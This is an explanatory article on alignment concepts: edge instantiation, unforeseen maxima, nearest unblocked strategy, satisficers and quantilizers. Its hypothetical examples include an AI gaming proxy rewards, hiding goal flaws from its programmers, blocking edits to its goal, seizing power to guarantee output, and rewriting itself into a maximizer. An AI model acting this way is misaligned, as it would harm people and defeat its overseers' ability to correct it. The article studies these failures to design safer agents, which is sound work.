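# Edge Instantiation, Unforeseen Maxima and the Case for Mild Optimization

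## Goals, proxies and the argument about maximizing them

Edge instantiation and unforeseen maximum are two concepts in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents do what their designers want. Both concern an agent that pursues an imperfect statement of a goal as hard as it can. An unforeseen maximum is an option that scores higher on the stated goal than anything the designers thought of, and that they would not want. Edge instantiation is the claimed tendency of the top-scoring option to lie at an extreme that looks bizarre to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about both concepts around 2015 and 2016.

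If Yudkowsky is right, a powerful agent that seeks the highest possible score is dangerous whenever the score leaves out something we care about. One remedy is mild optimization, which means building an agent that tries less hard to raise its score. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, published the first formal design of this kind, which she called a quantilizer. It picks at random from the best few percent of a set of actions that people already trust.

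### Utility, options and maximizers

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, where a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that count as better. The practice goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In this literature, an agent is any system that produces a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, and "goal" does not imply feelings or desires. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), count a system as having goals if it is optimizing some objective function, and as having beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions about it.

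Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent needs a way to score a gamble. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write π for a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet, and o for an outcome. Then

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The option space is the set of all policies (or single actions, or plans) that the agent can consider and carry out. A maximizer computes this number for everything in its option space and takes the option with the highest one. Real systems can only approximate that, but the maximizer has long served as the standard idealization of a rational agent, which is why an argument against maximizers matters to people who will never build a perfect one.

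In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi wanted fewer rats in the city and paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in, using tails as a proxy for dead rats. According to the historian Michael Vann, officials began to notice live rats without tails, because catchers were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed. Inspectors later found people on the edge of the city raising rats for the bounty.

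In an example with invented numbers, a household that spends the week trapping rats in the sewers has an even chance of getting 40 tails or 20, so its expected score is 30. A household that breeds rats at home has an 80 percent chance of getting 100 tails and a 20 percent chance of losing the litter and getting none, so its expected score is 80. A household that maximizes expected tails will therefore breed rats, which removes none from the city, whereas trapping would remove about 30.

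The count of tails is a proxy, a measurable goal that only approximates the real one. The proxy is usually called U and the true goal V, where V is whatever the designers actually want, including the parts they failed to write down. The government's V was a city with fewer rats and less plague, and its U was the number of tails. Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

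The bounty was reasonable as long as people could only trap rats, since more tails then meant fewer rats. It failed when residents found options that the officials had not considered. The harm therefore depends on the option space as well as on the error in U, and a designer who checks U only against the options that come to mind may find nothing wrong with it. In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky distinguished the policies a programmer thinks about when choosing U from the possibly far larger set that the finished AI will search.

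Taylor and colleagues give a version for machines. Suppose engineers want an AI that puts lunch in a room, and they train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever food is there. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick that fools the person would together produce the same signals as a real sandwich, so the training data don't show whether the system should deliver food or fake the signals. A stronger system could find a way to fake them that a weak one might never find. Taylor and colleagues conclude that greater ability can make a system worse at the task its programmers intended, because it is better at finding loopholes.

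### Perverse instantiation, the wider class

The best-known name for this kind of failure is perverse instantiation, which predates Yudkowsky's two terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for cases where an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. In one of his examples, the programmers ask for human smiles, and the AI paralyses people's facial muscles into a permanent grin.

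According to LessWrong's *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky's concept of edge instantiation is a special case of his unforeseen maximum, which is in turn a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. The nesting has confused some readers, and one asked in a comment on the unforeseen maximum page whether Yudkowsky's two concepts were distinct.

Unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation are distinct ideas. Calling something an unforeseen maximum partly describes the designer, who missed an option. Breeding rats was an unforeseen maximum for the officials in Hanoi, though it wasn't a very extreme option. Edge instantiation is a claim about where maxima tend to be. It predicts that the missed option will usually be strange, and that if the designer rules it out, the next-best option will be strange too. A person could accept that designers overlook options and still doubt that those options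 are typically so strange or so harmful. Much of the later disagreement is about that stronger claim.

### How the ideas developed

Yudkowsky's two pages appeared on Arbital, a website that he and the programmer Alexei Andreev started in 2015 as a would-be successor to Wikipedia, with explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Yudkowsky was one of the most prolific of its many contributors, who also included Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team (2025) estimates that Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words there, mostly about alignment.

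The main dates are these.

- 2001: Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed machines that learn to recognize human happiness, from smiles among other signs, and work to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might prefer vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces. The objection reached print in 2008.
- 2009: Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, told the Singularity Summit that the best goal for an AI would be progress in compressing its sensory data. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an AI could manufacture data for the purpose.
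- 21 October 2011: Stuart Armstrong posted "Satisficers want to become maximisers", an early warning about agents that settle for good enough. The date is in LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- January 2015: Andreev and Yudkowsky began work on Arbital.
- 28 September 2015: Taylor posted a proof that quantilizers get the most expected utility possible under a certain limit on cost. LessWrong's *Quantilization* has the date of this post and of a second one, from 9 January 2016, which tied the idea to Goodhart's law.
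- 29 November 2015: MIRI announced Taylor's full paper, which was to be presented at a workshop of the AAAI-16 conference.
- 12 March 2016: Yudkowsky made the last edit to the edge instantiation page.
- 2016: Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published MIRI's agenda for machine learning, with mild optimization as one of its eight topics.

The available dates do not show whether Yudkowsky wrote up edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima before or after Taylor's September 2015 post on quantilizers, so they do not support reading the quantilizer as an answer to a problem he had already posed. The site's history puts the first drafts of the edge instantiation page between January 2015, when the project began, and March 2016. Andreev wrote in *Arbital postmortem*, warning that his dates were fuzzy, that there was little to look at when he showed the site to people around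 April 2015 and that a private version opened to MIRI at the end of that year. Yudkowsky was the only serious user for most of this time. The page went through several drafts before its last edit, and one of the earlier ones, preserved on LessWrong, still uses the name "UnforeseenOptimum" for the broader concept. All this makes 2015 the likeliest year for both ideas in their written form.

Yudkowsky called limited optimization an open problem on the edge instantiation page and did not mention quantilizers, which might suggest that he wrote the page before September 2015. But this is weak evidence. In its 2016 agenda, with Taylor as first author, MIRI still described it as an open problem to build systems that try as hard as necessary and no harder. People at MIRI evidently did not think that the quantilizer had solved the problem, so Yudkowsky could have known about it and still called the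 problem open.

The pages and the quantilizer are better read as parallel work at one small institute, prompted by a worry that was already more than a decade old. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and as a way to avert perverse instantiation. Armstrong had published on satisficing and Bostrom on perverse instantiation before Arbital existed. This matters for judging the quantilizer, because Taylor did not design it to meet each objection on Yudkowsky's pages. It sometimes fails to meet one because Taylor's paper addressed a different question.

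### Four views and what divides them

Four positions have come out of this work. They overlap, and Yudkowsky has some sympathy with all of them.

The first is the warning that a sufficiently capable maximizer of an imperfect U will tend to end up at an extreme its designers never pictured. Patching U one loophole at a time will not help much, because the maximum moves to the next loophole.

A second group of proposals would keep the imperfect goal and change how hard the agent pursues it. The oldest is the satisficer, which accepts any option whose score passes a fixed threshold. The broader aim is mild optimization, which Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates with an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and stops.

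Taylor argues that telling an agent to stop at good enough leaves open which of the many good-enough options it takes, and some of those may be terrible. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which assigns a probability to each action and which people have reason to think is fairly safe. For example, γ could be the distribution of actions a human would take in the same position. The quantilizer ranks actions by U and samples from the top fraction of γ, so an action that is very rare under γ stays fairly rare however high it scores.

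Other researchers would rather work on agents that learn V from people, stay uncertain about it and ask, imitate a human directly, or avoid large side effects of any kind. They think a cap on optimization treats a symptom, and that a good enough goal or a different kind of agent would make the cap unnecessary.

The choice between them depends largely on how U differs from V. If a slightly wrong U leads to only a slightly worse result, maximizing is tolerable and the sensible course is to keep improving U. If it can lead to a result that is worthless or worse, no realistic amount of care in writing the goal is enough, and there is a strong case for limiting how hard the agent optimizes. Intuition is a poor guide here, but mathematicians and computer scientists have since worked out conditions under which each case occurs.

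Another difficulty for the quantilizer is that its trusted set, γ, may contain almost none of the actions that would make a powerful AI worth building. Ordinary human actions are a natural choice for γ because they rarely cause global catastrophes, but they also rarely produce advances such as a cure for Parkinson's disease. To reach actions that rare, the agent would have to sample from a tiny top fraction of γ, and the smaller the fraction, the weaker the protection.

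Long-term safety is a problem for every kind of restrained agent. A guarantee about one decision may offer little protection after a million decisions, each slightly riskier than what a human would have done. An agent that does not maximize might also build or become one that does, if that is a good enough way to get its task done. Armstrong raised this concern about satisficers in 2011. An agent is called reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding, and it is disputed which mild designs have that property.

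In 2016 people could argue about these matters only with theorems and thought experiments, but language models have since made part of the dispute measurable. Developers often use best-of-n sampling, in which they draw n answers from a model and keep the one that a second model scores highest. The score is a proxy for what people want, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high score. Researchers can therefore raise n and check whether the true quality of the answers keeps rising with the score, levels off, or falls.

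## The case that a maximizer ends up at an extreme nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky's first claim is that a designer can check a goal in good faith and still get it wrong. In his Arbital schema, Π_N is the set of policies the designer considers, and Π_M is the larger set the finished agent searches.

1. The designer looks through Π_N and finds that one policy, π1, has the highest expected score on the proxy, E[U | π1].
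2. The designer also judges that π1 is good by the true goal, meaning that E[V | π1] is higher than the V to expect otherwise.
3. The designer concludes that an agent maximizing U will carry out π1, and that building one is therefore a good idea.
4. The agent searches Π_M. This contains π1, but it also contains an achievable policy π0 that the designer never considered, with E[U | π0] > E[U | π1].
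5. The agent carries out π0. If π0 is much worse than π1 by V, or does outright harm, the project has failed.

The mistake is in the third step. The first two can both be correct, and further checking of π1 won't expose the problem, because nothing is wrong with π1. The designer needs to show that no policy in Π_M scores higher than π1 on U. People can't check this by listing policies if the agent can come up with more of them than they can.

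Testing the agent first may not help. Yudkowsky describes a related failure, the "context disaster", which has the same form with different sets. Π_N becomes the options the agent has during development, and Π_M becomes the options it has after it grows more capable. The agent behaves well in every test because π0 is still out of its reach. In this case the designer has observed good behavior, not just predicted it, and the failure can occur whether somebody wrote the goal down or the agent learned it in training.

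### Schmidhuber's compression goal

Yudkowsky's worked example is the goal that Schmidhuber presented at the 2009 Singularity Summit. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that records everything it senses and tries to compress the record, which means using regularities in the data to store it in fewer bits. The agent receives a reward proportional to the bits each improvement saves, and it chooses its actions to maximize this reward. One of Schmidhuber's examples is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that lets us store many observations of falling objects in far less space.

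Schmidhuber argues that science and art are by-products of such a drive, because scientists and artists both look for or create data with regularities nobody had noticed. According to Discover, the title of his 2009 talk described compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humor.

He had thought about bad ways an agent might score well, such as sitting in the dark, where its data would be perfectly compressible, or staring at a screen of white noise, where everything would be new. Darkness leaves nothing more to compress and noise never becomes compressible, so the agent makes no progress in either case and his goal rewards neither.

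The option Yudkowsky raised from the audience fell between these two. The agent builds a device that encrypts a long run of zeros with a secret key, shows the agent the result, and later reveals the key. Until then the stream looks like noise, so the agent has to store it bit by bit. Once the agent has the key, it can compress the whole stream to the key and a short instruction to encrypt zeros with it. If the stream is a trillion bits long and the key is 128 bits, the agent saves almost a trillion bits, and the device can start again with a new key. In the schema, π1 is "do art and science" and π0 is the device, which scores far higher on U but is worth almost nothing by V.

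The objection holds up under technical scrutiny, though only for some agents. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives a version that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a seed of n bits into a random-looking sequence of 2ⁿ bits. An agent that doesn't know the seed needs on the order of 2ⁿ bits to store the sequence. Learning the seed reduces this to the order of n bits, so increasing n can make the compression gain arbitrarily large.

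Whether this counts as progress depends on how the agent scores a compression program. Suppose only the program's length counts. Then a short program can try every possible seed against the beginning of the sequence until one fits, so the agent already has a description of about n bits before it learns the seed, and learning it saves nothing. Suppose instead that the score also includes the logarithm of the running time. Trying all the seeds takes on the order of n·2ⁿ steps, the logarithm of that is n + log n, and learning the seed saves only about log n bits. But no real agent can try 2ⁿ seeds when n is large, and Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power. Looks concedes that the objection stands for those agents.

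Looks suggests weighting the reward by the kind of data, with zero for pseudorandom sequences and more for the contents of books or pictures of faces. That would exclude the device by writing a piece of V into U, but somebody would have to supply sensible weights for every kind of data the agent might find or make.

Schmidhuber's written proposal is more modest than the one Yudkowsky attributes to the talk, which made compression progress the best and most moral goal for an AI. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber writes that many systems have the real goal of solving externally set problems, and he offers curiosity as a built-in aid for when external rewards are rare. The encryption device is most damaging if compression progress is the agent's only goal. It remains a problem if the agent simply adds the curiosity reward to the external one, since a long enough stream of curiosity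 rewards would outweigh any fixed external reward.

The idea is still in use. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) propose that self-improving systems choose what to learn from next by how much further compression they expect from it. They prove that, under two standard assumptions about what data are likely, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, so a system should favor material that has recently yielded progress. This rule uses only the shape of the progress curve. Herrmann and Schmidhuber would account for the content of the data through the choice of prior, the system's starting assumption about what data it will meet. They also want the system to generate its own material without human filtering, so presumably the prior would have to keep out encrypted zeros.

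### Why designers might not think of it

In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky also offers a psychological explanation, which he labels as speculation. He suggests that when people look for ways to reach a goal, they search among options they would like themselves, so someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite. He notes that chess players seem to be a counterexample, since they manage to find the moves they would least like their opponents to make. He answers that taking an opponent's point of view is a separate mental step, which people may skip for an AI they feel warmly about.

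He also suggests that people confuse the helpful with the optimal. A designer shows that doing science improves compression, but not that nothing else improves it more, which the argument requires. The designer may be picturing an agent that likes to produce some U as a hobby, whereas a maximizer chooses everything it does by its effect on U. Attachment to the goal can also keep people from seeing the problem. If U is apple pie, saying that a universe of nothing but apple pie would be worthless can sound like an attack on apple pie.

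The evidence for all this is thin. It consists of Schmidhuber's talk, two published proposals to train an AI on smiling faces (one of them in J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*) and some informal conversations. Yudkowsky reports that people often resist even after hearing about π0, which he takes as a sign of more than simple oversight. They might also have reasonably doubted that anyone would build such an agent. The schema doesn't depend on the psychology, however. It requires only an agent that can find good options its designer missed, and finding such options is much of the reason to build one.

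### Why the maximum should be extreme

The schema doesn't specify what π0 will look like, so it could be a mild disappointment or even a pleasant surprise. The prediction that it will be weird comes from edge instantiation, which Yudkowsky expects of most goals we might write down or teach.

His main example is Hibbard's smile proposal. The notes to MIRI's *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk by Yudkowsky, trace the "smile maximizer" to that proposal. The smiley faces in Yudkowsky's objection would be microscopic because an agent can make more faces from the same material if each one is smaller. Suppose the agent has 1 kg of material and a detector that accepts anything of the right shape as a smile. It can make 10 faces of 100 g each, or a million faces of 1 mg each. Every tenfold cut in the mass of a face multiplies the score by ten. An agent that maximizes the count will therefore make the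 smallest faces the detector accepts, which means a billion faces if the limit is a microgram.

The designers never mentioned size, probably because it hardly varied among the human faces they had in mind. Yudkowsky stresses on LessWrong that the problem goes beyond an ambiguous instruction. If "smile" were merely vague and the agent picked at random among the things that fit, the result might be odd in any direction, or quite normal. A maximizer errs towards whatever value of the neglected variable gives the highest score.

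The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online discussion of AI at Edge.org. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may hate the result.

### When the edge claim holds and when it fails

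A second example shows what Russell's "often" depends on. Suppose a society can have at most 10 units of safety and freedom combined (safety + freedom ≤ 10). An agent that maximizes only safety will choose 10 units of safety and 0 of freedom. This puts numbers on a case Yudkowsky mentions, in which an AI that optimizes for human safety drives human freedom to zero.

Suppose the agent instead maximizes √safety + √freedom. Square roots have diminishing returns: the first unit of freedom adds 1 to the score, and the tenth adds only about 0.16. Moving a little from the more plentiful good to the scarcer one therefore always raises the score, until the agent has 5 units of each. Its score is then about 4.47, compared with 3.16 for safety alone. This split is still on a boundary in the geometric sense, because it uses the whole budget, but it is not a weird extreme.

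Both agents maximize equally hard, but the first agent's score leaves out freedom, and that agent can increase safety by giving up freedom. The edge claim depends on both conditions. If safety and freedom each had their own limit of 10, an agent maximizing safety would have no reason to reduce freedom or to protect it. If some freedom improved safety, say because people who can speak openly report hazards, the agent would keep as much freedom as helped.

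Adding the missing variable to the score isn't enough. An agent that maximizes 2 × safety + freedom will again choose 10 units of safety and 0 of freedom, because the score treats a unit of safety as worth two units of freedom however scarce freedom becomes. So "left out" has to cover things the score gives too little weight, including things whose value rises as they become scarce.

The example also shows that an extreme need not be a disaster. If the true goal V is √safety + √freedom, an agent that ignores freedom still achieves 71 percent of the best possible V. If V is safety multiplied by freedom, the same choice scores 0, against 25 for an even split. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on a claim he calls fragile value, which is that V has a narrow peak among the outcomes a very capable agent could bring about. This is a substantial assumption, and later theorems about imperfect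 proxies bear on it.

A designer might hope to avoid extremes by asking for an ordinary amount of something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, grants that Russell's remark is not obviously true for goals of this kind. In the post's example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional means, 15 by efficient means, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. Taking over helps an AI told to make as many widgets as possible, but an AI told to make 15 seems to have no use for so much power.

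But the world is uncertain, so the AI has to care about chance as well. If v is the number of widgets and the AI's score is −(v − 15)², its expected score under a policy π is

E[−(v − 15)² | π] = −var(v | π) − (E[v | π] − 15)².

The second term is zero for an ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets. The first term, the variance, measures how far output strays from its average, and the AI can keep reducing it. With invented numbers, a factory with a standard deviation of 2 widgets scores −4. One with spare machines and control over its suppliers might get the standard deviation down to 0.1 and score −0.01. The author extends the sequence to an AI that removes any people who might interfere. Only an AI with enough power could do this, but the score includes no penalty for it. The AI still aims for an ordinary number of widgets, but it seeks extreme certainty of producing that number.

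### Each claim without the other

Designers can miss a maximum that isn't extreme, as the rat bounty in Hanoi showed. A maximum can also be extreme without surprising anyone. An engineer who asks a computer for the lightest beam that will carry a given load expects a beam with no spare thickness, so she sets a safety margin beforehand and gets the result she wanted. Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" only for cases that go wrong, but maxima tend to lie at edges whether or not anyone foresees them.

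He connects the two claims in Arbital's discussion of weird alternatives. Leaving a variable unconstrained pushes the maximum towards outcomes that break the usual patterns of human experience, such as the pattern that people don't solve most problems with tiny molecular objects. We take those patterns for granted when we search for options. If both claims are true, the best-scoring option tends to lie where a designer is least likely to look, which is a much worse problem than either claim implies by itself.

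### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky names two premises on LessWrong. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. If so, a smile maximizer may understand what its makers meant, but it won't act on this unless somebody has built it to. Without this premise, one could hope that a clever enough maximizer would work out what they meant and do that.

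The other premise is the complexity of value, the thesis that no short description captures everything people care about. If V were simple, a programmer could write it out in full, and its maximum, however odd it looked, would be what we wanted. Arbital uses *Hamlet* to illustrate Yudkowsky's view that we shouldn't expect a simple U to find the best outcomes by V, just as we shouldn't expect to find a 1,000-byte program that prints roughly the text of the play.

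The comparison makes it very unlikely that a simple U will match V, but U could differ from V and still have its maximum somewhere acceptable. Someone could believe that human values are enormously complex and also that a world which got half of them right would be about half as good. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that value is fragile, which does not follow from its complexity.

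He also assumes that the agent searches well. He says the problem is much less severe for weak agents, so observing them can't easily settle whether he is right.

### Why patches might not help

The natural response to any particular π0 is to forbid it. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines what could happen next. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and does people favors. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every drug they can name, and it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid the AI to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people will take heroin voluntarily. After each fix, it behaves well until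 its options grow again. Eventually it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing its goal, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

When the AI's goal U_i has a maximum X_i that the programmers dislike, they add a penalty P_i to get a new goal U_{i+1}. Once the AI has more options, the new maximum is very close to X_i but differs just enough to escape the penalty. The programmers can keep adding penalties only while the AI lets them. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system that knows its programmers would repair a flawed goal has an incentive to hide the flaw, because its current goal is unlikely to be met once it starts pursuing a different one.

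Yudkowsky expects patches to fail only when three conditions hold. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, so that whatever made a forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list those similar options. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the center square and be sure that no other square is secretly equivalent, but very many chemicals work more or less like heroin. Third, the programmers must be unable to say exactly what counts as success. Chess is also a rich domain, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to patch the program's definition of winning.

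Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate the third condition because their own values make the task look easy. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated. An instruction to do X but not in some weird, worthless way also sounds short, but an agent would need most of what we know about worth to carry it out. He therefore prefers systems that stay within a set of approved strategies to systems that may do anything not on a list of prohibitions.

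The evidence from practice is only suggestive. Yudkowsky cites businesses that respond to a new law by moving to the nearest practice that barely complies with it. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when a rule change blocked one strategy, the program found another nearby. The post itself discusses whether an AI could learn from a few patches to infer the others that people would want, including quite different ones such as a ban on imprisoning small children. The author leaves this open, partly because the AI might learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

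The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in a comment on Arbital. He agreed that "maximize X, minus some bad solutions" is hopeless, so he expected that sensible people wouldn't build such a thing. He thought an AI researcher who dismisses the problem may believe that advanced systems won't pursue explicit goals at all. Yudkowsky proposed that they really differed on whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Christiano had in mind agents that choose the actions a person would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such an agent, once designed in detail, would turn out to maximize something at some stage.

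## The case for agents that stop at good enough

If forbidding bad options one at a time fails, designers have to change either the goal itself or the way the agent pursues it. In his discussion of edge instantiation on LessWrong, Yudkowsky lists the ways out that he could see:

- Give the agent a goal with full coverage, meaning one that includes everything we care about, so that there is no neglected variable for it to push to an extreme.
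- Build limited optimizers, which are powerful agents that predictably come up only with solutions people would consider non-extreme.
- Build low-impact agents, which avoid plans with large effects on anything, whether or not we value it.
- Find some other escape.

The last item makes the list complete by definition, so Yudkowsky's substantive claim is that one of the other three seems critical for powerful agents in the real world. Full coverage would mean writing down or teaching V in full, which is very hard if human values are as complex as he thinks. With limited optimization or low impact, designers could leave things out of the goal and still hope for an acceptable result. Yudkowsky regarded both as open problems.

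### What "just" means in "just paint the cars"

Mild optimization became the usual name for limited optimization. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, a mildly optimizing AI that has painted its one car pink does not go on to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a larger version of the problem, in which the users ask for every car on Earth to be pink. The difficulty is building an AI that just paints the cars. The AI might instead paint everything in the world pink, to be sure of including anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint, because white is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. Or it might build self-replicating machines that keep multiplying after painting the last car.

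The "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. A task AGI carries out short-term jobs that its users give it, and mild optimization suits such jobs because they can be finished. Yudkowsky thought a task AGI might be safer than a system that makes long-term plans and runs open-ended operations on its own.

### A goal with a ceiling

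Yudkowsky tests the simplest remedies on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. In his version, someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron and expects it to add four buckets of water and shut down. If the AI's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the AI floods the workshop.

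Suppose the designer then forbids the AI to move more than 50 kg of material. Four ten-liter buckets of water weigh about 40 kg, so the AI could still do the job as intended. But it could also use its 50 kg to build machines that build more machines, and these could flood the workshop.

A more promising idea is to put a ceiling on the score. Let U be 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing. The expected score of a policy π is then

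E[U | π] = P(full | π) · 1 + P(not full | π) · 0 = P(full | π).

An agent that maximizes this number maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI calculates that it can raise this probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 by making copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or something removes the water. The gain is only 0.0009, but flooding the workshop doesn't lower U, so the AI floods it again.

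A designer who foresaw this could subtract 0.01 from the score for a flood, and the AI would then stop at four buckets. But this is another patch that covers only the harm the designer thought of. More generally, Yudkowsky argues that a maximizer will use all the energy it can get if, for every outcome it could expect, there is a better one that takes slightly more energy. A ceiling on U does not remove this condition, because the probability of success can keep rising towards 1 without reaching it.

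The condition is an idealization, and a household robot would soon run out of useful ways to make sure the cauldron is full. A very capable AI, like the one that had to make 15 widgets, would have many more.

### Accepting any plan above a threshold

The obvious fix is to treat a 99.9 percent chance of success as no worse than a 99.99 percent chance. A satisficer does this by accepting any policy whose expected score meets a threshold, such as 0.95, and it gains nothing by going higher.

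Yudkowsky considers this an improvement because the rule at least permits the AI to paint the car and stop. But it also permits the extreme plans. Pouring four buckets passes the threshold with 0.999, and flooding the workshop passes with 0.9999. Raising the threshold would make this worse, because it would rule out the modest plan first.

Bostrom had suggested satisficing in *Superintelligence* and acknowledged this flaw. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. If that plan meets the requirement, as it may well do, the system has no reason to look further.

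A satisficer would work fine if it found easy plans before extreme ones. But then the order of the search would keep people safe, and the threshold would only determine when the search ends. A designer who relies on a satisficer still has to explain why it would find the easy plans first.

A bare threshold can also let an agent waste a good opportunity, as Yudkowsky points out in Arbital's *Other-izing*. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and a plan with an expected score of 0.98 could follow that plan with a probability of 97 percent and otherwise do something worthless. Its expected score would be 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.951, which still meets the threshold. We would be disturbed to see an otherwise well-designed AI do this.

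Satisficers may also accept wild gambles if their utility has no ceiling. A reader of Armstrong's 2011 post on satisficers described an agent that needs an expected nine paperclips. It would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The reader suggested counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome. The agent would then reject the gamble, but it could still pick an extreme plan that reliably produced nine.

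### One maximizing step

In a complex AI, different parts may contribute to a decision by proposing plans, predicting their results, or managing memory. Yudkowsky argues on LessWrong that if one part optimizes hard, it can bring back extreme solutions, even if the AI as a whole accepts any solution above a threshold.

His example is a satisficer in which one of the algorithms that suggest plans minimizes its use of disk space. A plan to keep pouring water might take less space to store than a plan to pour four buckets, check the level and shut down. The algorithm would then suggest the plan that causes a flood, and the final check would accept it because the cauldron will almost certainly be full. No part of the AI was maximizing the score for filling the cauldron. The plan is extreme because nobody considered how minimizing disk space would affect it.

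Yudkowsky notes that programmers have many opportunities to introduce such a step, since code that takes the top-ranked candidate is just as easy to write as code that takes a random high-ranking one. He later included a stricter rule in a work of fiction, as part of a list of principles for building a limited AI. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list. Under this rule, any part of the system that had to learn its model of a problem must look for an adequate solution rather than the best one, and stop when it has one. The rule makes an exception for small formal problems that programmers can define in advance. Searches also have limits, so a part of the system might look for a strategy for five minutes and then give up.

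The list describes how a mild system should work internally, but not how to build one. Programmers can follow the rule in code they write by hand. If they train a system instead, they would also need to find out what kind of search it has learned, which is itself a hard problem.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

Even a satisficer with no maximizing step may later acquire one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes an agent that aims for nine expected paperclips and can stop once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. If reaching the target takes a complicated plan, the agent could work out the plan itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the planning to its new version. According to Armstrong, a maximizer of U achieves at least as much expected U as a satisficer, unless other agents penalize it for being a maximizer. The maximizer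 could therefore reach any target the satisficer could, and the rewrite may be simpler for an agent that can easily modify itself.

This shows that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. Several readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not keep the agent above its threshold, and another reader gave an example.

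Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, and she appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected total is ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and get 10, for an expected total of ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the game starts.

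One reply was that Sally wouldn't need to change if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That seems right for this game, where only the best strategy reaches the target. But as someone noted in a further comment, it does not hold in general, because when several strategies pass the threshold, the satisficer can still choose among them in its usual way.

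Yudkowsky calls a satisficer reflectively consistent, meaning that it can approve of its own way of deciding. MIRI had formal results, with some caveats, in which a satisficer approves a similar satisficer as its successor. But he says it is not reflectively stable, because it can also approve other ways of deciding, including maximizing. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denies that satisficers are even consistent, since in some situations they would prefer to become maximizers. Both agree that a satisficer may not remain one, but they seem to define consistency differently. Yudkowsky requires only that an agent can approve of its own kind, while Armstrong requires that it always would.

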